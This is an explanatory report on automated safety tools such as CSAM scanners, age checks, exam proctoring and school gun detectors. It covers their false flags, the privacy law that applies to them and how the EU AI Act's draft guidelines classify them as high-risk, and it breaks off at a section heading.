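# Safety and Oversight Tools as High-Risk AI Systems

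## How a protective tool can do harm

A safety tool is any system that people use to protect others or to enforce rules by watching, sorting or flagging. The chat platform Discord runs one that compares uploaded images with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). From May to early July 2026, a bug in this system led Discord to ban people for posting pictures of grids, such as chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Discord permanently suspended one user, supposedly for CSAM, after they posted a Minecraft screenshot. Discord issued around 8,200 wrongful bans, according to *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026).

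Safety tools also include age checks on websites, programs that watch students during exams, gun detectors on school cameras, and the logs that companies keep of what their AI systems do. The EU's AI Act classes some of these as high-risk, based on the provider's intended use. A safety tool usually works by raising flags. A flag is an automated mark that a person, account or item may need attention, not a finding of wrongdoing. Many tools raise flags by profiling, which the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, defines in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate certain things about an individual.

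Age assurance means checking age by document (age verification), face (age estimation) or behaviour (age prediction). Age prediction is a form of profiling. In September 2026 Discord announced that it had estimated its users' age groups from account signals, such as how long an account has existed and the kinds of servers (group chat spaces) its owner belongs to. It promised that more than 90% of users would not have to confirm their age. This spares most adults a document check, but Discord has to profile them to identify them as adults.

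### Intrusion, error and later use

Safety tools create three separate hazards, and they fall on different people.

Intrusion falls on everyone the tool monitors, even if it never makes a mistake. A scanner that looks for CSAM in private messages has to process the messages of people who have never sent any. Under EU law that processing already limits a right: the Court of Justice has held that it does not matter whether the information is sensitive or whether anyone suffered inconvenience. What does vary is how serious the intrusion is. The court's criteria, which the EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) collects, include the sensitivity of the data, the scale of the processing, the number of people with access, whether the people concerned know about it, and whether the data allow precise conclusions about their private lives. (The EDPS, or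 European Data Protection Supervisor, advises EU lawmakers on privacy.)

A protective tool can harm the people it wrongly flags, and how badly depends on what happens next. In November 2026, Google's automated defence against account hijacking suspended a developer's account by mistake. Google compared the system to a bank's fraud monitoring and said that it produces false positives in rare cases. Sharma (2026) points out in *A Google account ban just went viral* that losing a Google account can mean losing email, photos and the means of resetting passwords everywhere else. The developer got his account back within a day, after millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had stepped in, whereas most people in his position have only the appeal form.

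Appeals at Meta often go to more AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Whether a second automated check helps depends on the kind of error. *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, from the technology blog Educated Guesswork, separates random errors, which a repeat test may well correct, from deterministic ones, which tend to recur every time.

Later use is the hazard that data a company holds for one purpose will be used for another. A thief may steal the data, the police may obtain it with a court order, or the company may find a new use for it. A father in California, called Mark in press reports, photographed his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation. Google's scanner flagged the images, and the company disabled his account in February 2021. The police investigation that followed took nearly ten months, according to The Independent's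 *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. DIYPhotography's *Google flags medical photos of children as “sexual abuse”* reports that the search warrant covered everything in the account, including messages, videos, internet searches and location. The police found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Google held most of this data to run its ordinary services, not for the scanner, but one false flag gave investigators a reason to look through it.

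Reducing one hazard can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A more accurate scanner leads to fewer bans of innocent people but scans just as many messages. If the accuracy comes from collecting more data about each user, the scanner is more intrusive and more data is available for later use. Deleting the data quickly reduces how much is stored, but it may also destroy the record that a wrongly accused user needs for an appeal.

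### Why rare targets produce false flags

How often a flag is wrong depends on the tool and also on the population it monitors. Four quantities matter here:

- The base rate is the share of the monitored population that really has the trait the tool looks for.
- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people or items without the trait that the tool flags anyway.
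- Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose that a platform has 1,000,000 users and that 100 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 0.01%. Its tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The tool flags 90 of the 100 dangerous users. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, so precision is about 0.9%. In general:

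precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the result changes with the false-positive rate like this:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags (approx.) | Precision (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

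The false-positive rate has to fall to roughly the base rate before half the flags are right. Raising sensitivity barely improves precision. If the tool caught all 100 dangerous users at a false-positive rate of 1%, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Educated Guesswork gives the example of a COVID test that is wrong 5% of the time for both infected and uninfected people. If 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them are infected, it produces 95 correct positives and 45 false ones, a precision of 68%. Its false-positive rate is five times that of the platform's tool, but most of its positives are correct because one in ten people tested is infected.

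This is also why a single accuracy figure is nearly useless for rare traits. The platform's tool is right for about 99% of users, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right for 99.99% of them. It also matters whether an error rate is per user or per message. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% per message, someone who sends 10,000 harmless messages a year can expect about one false flag a year.

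A tool with low precision can still be useful. In the first row of the table, a flagged user is about 89 times as likely to be dangerous as an average user, and anyone searching for the 100 dangerous users has 10,089 accounts to check instead of a million. The 9,999 false flags may do little damage if a flag only displays a helpline number, but the same tool is very hard to defend if each flag sends the police to someone's door.

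### Moving the threshold

The platform mostly can't adjust the figures in the table at will. Many tools calculate a score, and the people who run them choose the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Educated Guesswork explains the difficulty with a home pregnancy test. The test responds to a hormone that is high in pregnant women, but the level takes time to rise, and women who are not pregnant also have a little of the hormone. A lower threshold catches more early pregnancies but causes more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. At the extreme, a broken test that always comes up positive has a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%.

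The lower rows of the table, where sensitivity stays at 90%, therefore require a better tool, not just a stricter setting. If the platform kept its tool and raised the threshold until the false-positive rate was 0.01%, sensitivity might drop to 40% (an invented figure, since the real one depends on how far the scores of dangerous and harmless users overlap). The tool would then raise about 100 false flags instead of 9,999, and precision would rise to about 29%, but it would miss 60 dangerous users instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which error rates don't measure.

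Age assurance involves the same choice. A site that wants to keep out minors can use software that estimates age from faces, and admit only people estimated to be at least 25. Very few children would pass, but this threshold would also exclude most adults under 25, including nearly all 18-year-olds.

### What human review changes

The usual answer to false flags is to have a person check them before anyone acts. This can work very well for errors. If trained reviewers check all 10,089 flags, the number of people who face wrongful action falls from 9,999 to the number whose flags the reviewers wrongly confirm.

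However, the reviewers can only clear those 9,999 people by looking at their messages or photos. Employees or contractors then see material that only software would otherwise have processed, and the number of people with access is one of the Court of Justice's criteria for a serious intrusion. Review thus reduces error but increases intrusion, and the size of the increase depends on the tool's precision. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, reviewers would open the accounts of about 100 harmless users instead of 9,999, and could spend more time on each flag.

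Human review can't protect users if its result doesn't reach the person or system that acts on the flag. Discord intended its staff to check each match, with at most a pause on the user's uploads until they had done so. A Chinese-language report, *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封* (楊, 2026), describes two faults: the system banned accounts outright instead of pausing uploads, and the bans stayed in place even after a reviewer had cleared the user. Discord says it has since restored every affected account, but a community note on X disputes this.

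An AI gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp packet. School safety officials checked the alert and quickly established that there was no weapon, but Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that armed police still handcuffed and searched the student.

### The legal tests

Courts use a proportionality test to decide whether an intrusion on a fundamental right is acceptable. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions on Russia, quotes the standard four-step British version. The court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure could have served, and whether the result strikes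 a fair balance between the individual and the community, given the severity of the consequences. EU courts ask much the same questions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) remarks that it is very often easy to show that a measure can achieve its aim, which leaves most of the argument to the last two steps. For the final balance, the EDPS (2020) provides a checklist for assessing an intrusion by its scope (how many people it affects), its extent (what data, and for how long) and its intensity (how much the data would reveal about private lives). A safety tool's false flags also belong in that balance, since they are part of the consequences.

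Necessity is also a rule of data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies as well as public bodies, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. When a law restricts privacy, the Court of Justice applies a strict version of the rule, under which the measure fails if a less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. Someone defending a scanner that reads every message can therefore reply that user reports are less intrusive but catch fewer cases. The critic must then dispute the figures or rely on the final balancing step. The defender needs figures too, because a measure that is not reasonably effective cannot count as necessary. The EDPS adds that the need for safeguards is greater when the processing is automated.

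Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from solely automated decisions, including ones that rest on profiling, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it, and where the person has given explicit consent. Even then, suitable safeguards must be in place, which may include a right to human intervention, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains. A company can therefore keep a tool outside Article 22 by having a human reviewer make the real decision. Under the ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, however, an organisation must still assess the impact on data protection if it evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means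 and bases significant decisions on the result. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The article remains in force in the EU, but the GDPR is up for amendment, and member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

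## Which safety tools the EU AI Act classes as high-risk

The GDPR covers almost every safety tool that handles personal data. The EU's AI Act adds further duties, most of them for the legal class of high-risk AI systems. A system belongs to this class if its purpose is on a list of uses written by lawmakers, who did not rank individual tools by how much harm they could do. High-risk systems are permitted, but the provider (the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it) and the deployer (the body that uses it) must meet extra requirements.

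The EU AI Act does not class many safety tools as high-risk. The most detailed guide to which ones qualify is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The original deadline was 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* by Bollard, King and colleagues (2026). The Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. No final version seems to have appeared by 5 December, so every classification below comes from the draft and could still change. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Secure Privacy expects the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to start from them.

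### The route through Annex III

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III and is the relevant route for most tools that watch, sort or flag people. Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

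A system in one of these areas can be high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses listed for that area, and the European Commission stresses that the list is exhaustive. The four education uses are deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits someone, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. A school system used for anything else falls outside the education entries, even if it monitors pupils closely.

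Article 7 lets the Commission add a use without a new law only if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore consider adding the monitoring of school corridors, which clearly falls under education. Moderating posts on an ordinary social network doesn't fit any of the areas, so adding it would probably take new legislation.

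A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. According to the European Commission, excluding a use does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. For example, a provider can't rely on the words "not for exams" in its terms of service if its brochure shows exam halls. The Commission also treats a system that its provider presents as suitable for any purpose as high-risk where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. If a school buys software for one purpose and then uses it for a high-risk purpose listed in Annex III, the school takes on the duties of a provider.

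Human review does not change whether a system is classed as high-risk. A program that watches for cheating remains high-risk even if a lecturer checks every flag, because the lecturer does not change what the program is for. Providers also can't avoid the classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, since the Commission assesses modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

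### The Article 6(3) exemptions

A system whose purpose is on the list can still get out. Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt it if it does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by school year or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by tidying the wording of a finished appraisal.
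- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A check for odd grading by a teacher is the standard example.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating the files.

The exemptions are meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. Software that scores or ranks files, or labels them "useful" or "less useful", does not qualify as procedural because its output is a judgement about them. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

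A provider may exempt a system that meets one of the conditions even if some risk remains, because there is no separate test of how risky the system is. The provider makes this assessment itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can overrule the assessment and penalize a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and simply grouping people by age, sex or height does not necessarily count as profiling. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The first function would normally fit the exemption for detecting patterns, but the second is profiling, so the software stays high-risk.

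Profiling prevents a system listed in Annex III from being exempted from the high-risk class, but it does not make an unlisted system high-risk. Discord's age prediction is profiling, but Annex III has no entry for estimating the age of a platform's users, so the system needs no exemption and the profiling rule does not apply.

### What the class requires, and from when

Providers have most of the duties. Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, they must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data for training and testing, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. Stating the accuracy may be the most valuable duty for a safety tool, because a school or an employer can hardly judge a flag without knowing how often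 the tool is wrong. Before marketing the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. For some biometric systems, an outside body must do this assessment.

Deployers of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor its performance and normally keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and that decision significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can, in most cases, ask for an explanation of the system's role.

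Under Article 27, some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A public university that monitors exams or a city council that scores its staff would therefore have to make an assessment, while a private warehouse company that scores its staff would not, even though its software is also high-risk.

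None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the EU amended the Act first. EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) that the Council gave its final approval in June. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the amendment is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and the new date is 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) have until 2 August 2028. The requirements for the eight Annex III areas did not change.

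The Act exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026 in one part and as the day the high-risk rules start to apply in another. Those dates used to be the same but now differ, so it is unclear whether an exam monitor launched this autumn would be exempt.

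### The draft's verdicts, tool by tool

The table shows how the European Commission classifies the main kinds of safety tool. "Exempt" means that the use is on the list but one of the Article 6(3) conditions applies.

| Tool | Class in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that watches for cheating during an exam | High-risk | Annex III lists the detection of prohibited behaviour during tests |
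| Plagiarism check on homework or essays | Not high-risk | Students do this work unsupervised, and nobody monitors them live |
| Software that confirms a human proctor's suspicion | Exempt | It improves the result of a completed human activity |
| Identity check on exam candidates | Exempt | It performs a procedural task, and a person decides what follows |
| Monitoring of corridors and canteens for bullying | Not high-risk | Its purpose is a safe school, not the policing of tests |
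| Age estimation from faces or typing | Not high-risk | Age is not a sensitive attribute under the GDPR |
| Content moderation of text and pictures | Not high-risk | It does not categorise people by biometric data |
| Detection of CSAM online | Not high-risk | It filters material without judging its reliability as evidence |
| Matching of faces or tattoos in CSAM with a database of suspects | High-risk | It identifies people remotely from biometric data |
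| Monitoring of workers' performance or behaviour | High-risk | Annex III lists it |
| Monitoring of workers purely for safety or to protect property | Not high-risk | It does not evaluate workers for employment purposes |
| Alerts about possible mistakes that only the worker sees | Not high-risk | They support the worker and tell the employer nothing |
| Detection of financial fraud in credit applications | Not high-risk | The entry on credit scoring has an exception for it |
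| Fraud flags on applications for public benefits | High-risk | A flag can delay or block an essential benefit |
| One-to-one identity verification | Not high-risk | It only confirms that people are who they claim to be |
| Tools solely for cybersecurity | Not high-risk | They have no direct role in physical safety |
| Cameras that read the mood of a concert crowd | High-risk | They infer emotions from biometric data |
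| Alarm for drowsy drivers | Not high-risk | Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
| Police software that detects weapons or unusual movements | Not high-risk | It does not identify or profile anyone |

"Not high-risk" in the table means outside the entry the Commission was discussing, but the tool may still fall under another entry. Corridor cameras, for example, become high-risk under the biometrics heading if they identify pupils remotely.

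The entry on exams covers supervised tests, online or in a hall, that count towards a grade. One of the two exemptions is hard to reconcile with the rest of the European Commission's draft. A human proctor notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen and asks an AI system to confirm or dispel the suspicion. The system analyses the student's data and reports that unusual typing patterns or excessive mouse movements are consistent with cheating. The Commission regards this as improving a completed human activity. Elsewhere in the draft, however, an improvement must not change the legal position of the person concerned, and a report like this could easily decide whether the student faces an investigation. Evaluating a student's behaviour from personal data also looks very much like profiling, which would rule out any exemption.

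Remote biometric identification, which the Act classes as high-risk, means finding out who someone is by comparing their face, voice, gait or similar data with a database, without their active involvement. Verification, which checks one person against their own record, is not in this class. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is therefore not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also compares the face with a criminal database. The European Commission justifies the difference by the likely impact, because remote identification can process large numbers of people who do not take part, while verification affects one person who does.

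The bar for active involvement is low. People are actively involved if they have to step in front of a camera, but not if they are only told that cameras are there. A system that checks faces against a blacklist at a stadium entrance is therefore outside the class, while one that searches footage from the stadium's ceiling cameras after an incident is inside it. The Commission even counts visitors to a fenced event as actively involved in a check against a watchlist of terrorism suspects, although they have little choice if they want to get in. The conditions are that they see notices in advance and have to stand in a marked zone facing the scanner.

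Age estimation falls outside the high-risk class for a much narrower reason. It uses biometric data to assign people to categories, but the high-risk entry for biometric categorisation covers only sensitive attributes, such as ethnic origin and health, and age is not one of them. The software's error rate and the number of people who have to show their faces to it do not affect the classification. Even when a categorisation system is not high-risk, Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, generally requires deployers to inform the people they use it on.

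The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Systems allowed under this exception are still high-risk. The European Commission is cautious about them because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and because the systems have limited reliability. A system that reads workers' faces for signs of panic, purely for safety, would fall under the Act's high-risk entry for biometrics, not the one for employment.

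The Act classes some similar police tools differently. A body-worn camera that flags an "aggressive posture", using gait, movement and facial analysis to judge whether someone is likely to fight, is high-risk because it infers a state of mind. Software that detects a fighting stance is not high-risk, though it would warn an officer about much the same person. A provider could probably describe many products as doing either.

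Annex III lists systems that "monitor and evaluate" workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission reads this as monitor or evaluate, so a system that does either is covered, whether or not the result affects anyone's pay. Behaviour includes punctuality, following workplace rules and dealings with trade unions. Paragraph 277 excludes systems that employers use exclusively for medical or safety reasons, to protect property and company assets, or to meet a legal obligation such as logging financial transactions. Paragraph 278 also excludes systems that help workers with their tasks without pushing them to produce more, as long as only the worker sees the flags.

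The exclusion applies only while a tool is used exclusively for the excluded purpose. For example, a camera that a warehouse installed to prevent theft also records who takes long breaks. Once the employer uses it for appraisals, the exclusion no longer applies, and the employer probably takes on a provider's duties because it changed the camera's purpose. But someone has to notice the change, and the workers, who are best placed to do so, may not know what their manager looks at.

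**Fraud.** A bank's system for detecting forged payslips or suspicious patterns in loan applications is not high-risk if detecting fraud is its main purpose, even if the result later feeds into a credit score. Life and health insurers have no such exception, and their fraud detection is outside the high-risk class only if it is a separate system from the one that assesses risk or sets prices. For public benefits, by contrast, the European Commission treats a system that flags sickness-benefit claims for a case handler as high-risk, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal. That argument is persuasive, but it also applies to bank customers. Someone whose mortgage application is held for a fraud check also loses access, at least for a while, to what the Act calls an essential service.

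**Cybersecurity.** A protective function normally makes a system in critical infrastructure high-risk, because that entry covers safety components, the parts that directly prevent physical harm. But the European Commission excludes systems that only provide cybersecurity, such as one that detects unauthorised access and warns customers before anyone misuses their passwords. Biometric systems used solely to protect networks or personal data are also excluded. Google's defence against account hijacking, which locked out an innocent developer, would not be high-risk either, because it is a cybersecurity tool and no entry in Annex III covers access to an email account.

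**Private bodies and the police.** The law-enforcement entries apply only to systems that the police or similar authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. A company acts on behalf of the police if they delegate a task to it or ask for its support in specific cases, but not if it acts voluntarily or because a law obliges it to. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that checks for money laundering because the law requires it, and so acts on its own behalf.

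Police software that classifies people by their online posts and flags potential extremists is high-risk because it profiles people in the course of detecting crime. A platform that runs a similar classifier over its own users and reports some of them to the police on its own initiative would fall outside the law-enforcement entries, even though the police may question those users in the same way.

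### One camera in several classes

A camera with software that recognises objects and postures can be high-risk in one use and not in another, even when it films the same people. It is high-risk when used to detect hidden phones in an exam hall, but not when the school moves it to the corridor to detect fights. In a warehouse, it is not high-risk when used to guard against theft, but becomes so once it measures how fast people pack.

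Critics can fairly object that this classification has little to do with intrusion. The corridor camera may well be more intrusive than the exam camera on the EDPS's checklist of scope, extent and intensity, since it records every pupil every day, while the exam camera records the candidates for a few hours. The classes also don't follow the harm that a false flag can do. In Maryland, armed police handcuffed a student after the AI gun detector mistook a crisp packet for a gun. The draft doesn't class a school's general safety monitoring or police detection of weapons as high-risk, so a similar system in Europe would most likely be outside the class.

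The European Commission leaves number-plate readers out of the high-risk category because they identify vehicles. But it comes close to conceding the point about intrusion when it adds that later use of the data could create "risks of surveillance overreach", for instance by making it possible to reconstruct someone's travels.

This classification is partly reasonable. Annex III mostly singles out systems that influence important decisions about people, and a student falsely accused of cheating can lose a qualification and perhaps a career. Other laws deal with intrusion itself. A corridor camera, for example, still has to satisfy the GDPR, including its rules on necessity and on solely automated decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must usually give the user its reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must offer a way to complain. The Commission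 repeats in the draft that a system is not lawful merely because it falls outside the high-risk class. It also defends the closed list on the grounds that a limited set of uses keeps the rules proportionate and spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden.

These other laws leave a gap, though, which concerns error more than privacy. The GDPR mainly binds whoever decides how to use the personal data, usually the school or the employer, while the high-risk duties bind the company that built the tool and include testing it and stating its accuracy. If the corridor camera is not classed as high-risk, the AI Act does not oblige its maker to give the school an accuracy figure. A careful school will ask for one in its contract, but whether it gets one depends on its bargaining power.

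It is also unclear how much certainty the list provides. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's commentary, welcomes the draft as the rigorous guidance that industry had asked for. This supports having detailed guidance but does not show that the lines between high-risk and other systems are in the right place. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital-rights group, asked for clearer interpretations of key provisions in its consultation response. It warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application, as CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports. This criticism is more about unclear lines than about the closed list itself, and the draft's treatment of the proctor's assistant and the fighting stance gives it some support. A provider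 with a product near one of these lines has an incentive to describe it in words that keep it out of the high-risk class, and the provider's own description decides the product's class until a market surveillance authority examines the product.

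## Exam proctoring and threat detection in schools

Software used to detect cheating during exams is high-risk under the AI Act because Annex III lists the monitoring of students during tests. Annex III doesn't list school safety, so software used to detect signs of violence or self-harm among students usually isn't high-risk. Most of the evidence on both kinds of software comes from the United States, where the Act doesn't apply and where demand for these tools grew sharply during the pandemic.

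### How proctoring software scores suspicion

Online proctoring uses a student's own webcam and microphone in place of a supervised hall. Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, distinguish three kinds: a person watches the student live, a person reviews the recording later, or software picks out suspicious moments for a person to check. Automated proctoring can track eye movements, recognise the student's face, detect other people or objects in the room and analyse the computer's logs. The European Commission's draft also describes a system that analyses typing patterns and mouse movements. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, examined the programs used for law exams, and Kwapisz and colleagues recount that one program kept running after the exam, logging applications and installing updates.

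Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities were using by 2022, photographs the student at the start of an exam and then records the session. It raises a flag if the student leaves the frame, if a different person appears or if it can't find a face, but also if the internet connection drops or the video quality falls. A proprietary algorithm turns the flags into a "priority score" of low, medium or high. The instructor gets a report with the high scores at the top and can watch the flagged moments instead of every full recording. The instructor can see which events the program flagged, but not how much each one added to the score.

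ExamSoft supplied the software for the bar exams (the licensing exams for lawyers) that many American states moved online in 2020. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) describes the procedure. The examinee takes a baseline selfie beforehand and another on exam day. ExamSoft records audio and video throughout, and the examinee's eyes must stay in view during each section, which lasts 60 to 90 minutes. After the exam, an AI tool searches the recording for anomalies, such as the examinee leaving the desk or having a drink in view. A human proctor also reviews the recording, without knowing what the AI tool flagged. The state bar then does its own review and makes all the decisions.

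### California's online bar exam

In October 2020, 8,920 people took California's bar exam online. The state bar disclosed in December that 3,190 of them, or 36%, were flagged for review, and it sent 432 people notices of a possible violation. By 8 January it had upheld 47 notices and had six left to decide, according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*. It had therefore cleared about 98% of the people flagged.

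If the 47 people were the only ones who broke the rules, the flags had a precision of about 1.5% and a false-positive rate of about 35%. Both figures are rough because the state bar upheld a notice only on clear and convincing evidence, so some of the people it cleared may have cheated, and nobody knows how many cheats the software missed. Many of the flags were also accurate about what test-takers did. Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) lists food, phones and gazing off-screen among the triggers. The software may well have been right that someone looked away, but looking away is weak evidence of cheating over nine and a half hours of exams.

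California's director of admissions, Amy Nuñez, said that more than 3,000 flags were "not alarming" for an exam of this size, and that the alternative would have been to halt the exam and delay people's careers. Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the accused, told ABA Journal that the state bar had sent the notices without anyone reviewing the recordings, but the state bar says its staff did an initial review. Either way, officials' choices had a large effect. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 online examinees, about 0.25%, whereas California sent notices to 4.8%. Cheating is very unlikely to have been 19 times as common in California. The head of another exam software company suggested that some states ignored glances off-screen that others treated as violations.

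A notice was serious even for people who were later cleared. One woman, already a lawyer at a large firm, received hers in December, two months after the exam. It stated that her eyes may have been out of view for a prolonged period. Until her lawyer intervened, she feared she would have to declare it to the officials who judge whether applicants are fit to practise. Another examinee learned that the software had marked him "not present" during exams he had completed. The state bar's main remedy for the next exam was to explain more clearly that a notice is not a finding.

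University students can face the same reversal of the burden of proof. *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* describes a student whose professor took a flag from the company ProctorU as proof of cheating. To clear herself, she had to get the video of her exam from ProctorU and arrange meetings with the professor and the dean. The university eventually reinstated her, but she wanted to know why nobody there had watched the video first.

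### Skin tone and disability

The main measurement of which students proctoring software flags also dates from autumn 2020. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, collected Respondus Monitor's reports on about 357 students from one exam in each of four science courses at the University of Louisville. They used photographs from the start of the exam to sort the students into three groups by skin tone.

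| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of exam time flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 7.64% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 3.33% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 1.56% |

Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high priority score, and women with the darkest skin were far more likely to get one than any other group. The most likely cause is that the program detects dark faces less reliably, since it flags students when it can't find a face. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* reports a similar problem with ExamSoft's program, which failed to identify a law student in New York even in the brightest room of his flat. The stated reason was "poor lighting", but he suspected that the real reason was his dark skin.

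The Louisville study covers one product at one university, with only 41 students in the darkest group, 24 of them women. It can't show how the software performs today. But the gap in average flags is fivefold, and even a careful instructor would not fully correct it, because starting with the high scores means spending more time on videos of dark-skinned students. Even if cheating is equally common in every group and the instructor never makes a mistake, dark-skinned students who cheat are more likely to be caught.

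ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, told US senators that the company had investigated claims of glitches related to race or gender and found none. He also argued that its human proctors remove any bias because they review the recordings blind. Blind review guards against the tendency to trust a machine's output, but more than a third of California's examinees were still flagged.

More recent research examines how monitoring affects honest students. Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 disabled students at American universities who had official exam accommodations and had recently taken monitored exams. Monitoring programs can flag fidgeting, repetitive self-soothing movements and trips to the toilet, all of which anxiety makes worse. The students worried that the software would misread them, and controlling how they looked took some of their concentration away from the exam. One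 said that "when you're being watched, you can't breathe". The interviews can't show how common this is, and most of the students were already anxious about exams. But they do reveal a harm that flag counts don't measure, because monitoring can lower a student's marks even if the student is never flagged.

### Whether proctoring reduces cheating

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a comparison by Dendir and Maxwell (2020) of 648 students in two online courses, where average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower under webcam proctoring than in earlier terms without it. Less cheating would explain the drop, but so would stress from the camera or other differences between the terms. It also cites Chan and Ahn (2023), who studied roughly 2,000 students in 18 courses and found a correlation of 0.59 between students' unproctored online scores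 and their scores in supervised exams. They concluded that cheating was either not widespread or not very effective.

Both studies used exams from before students had modern AI assistants, so they probably understate how much an unsupervised student can gain by cheating now. That strengthens the case for supervising exams, though not necessarily for automated flags. If students cheat less because they know a camera is on, a university could keep the recordings and review one only when it has some other reason for suspicion. Recording would still intrude on every student, but this approach would avoid most false flags.

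### Software that reads students' accounts

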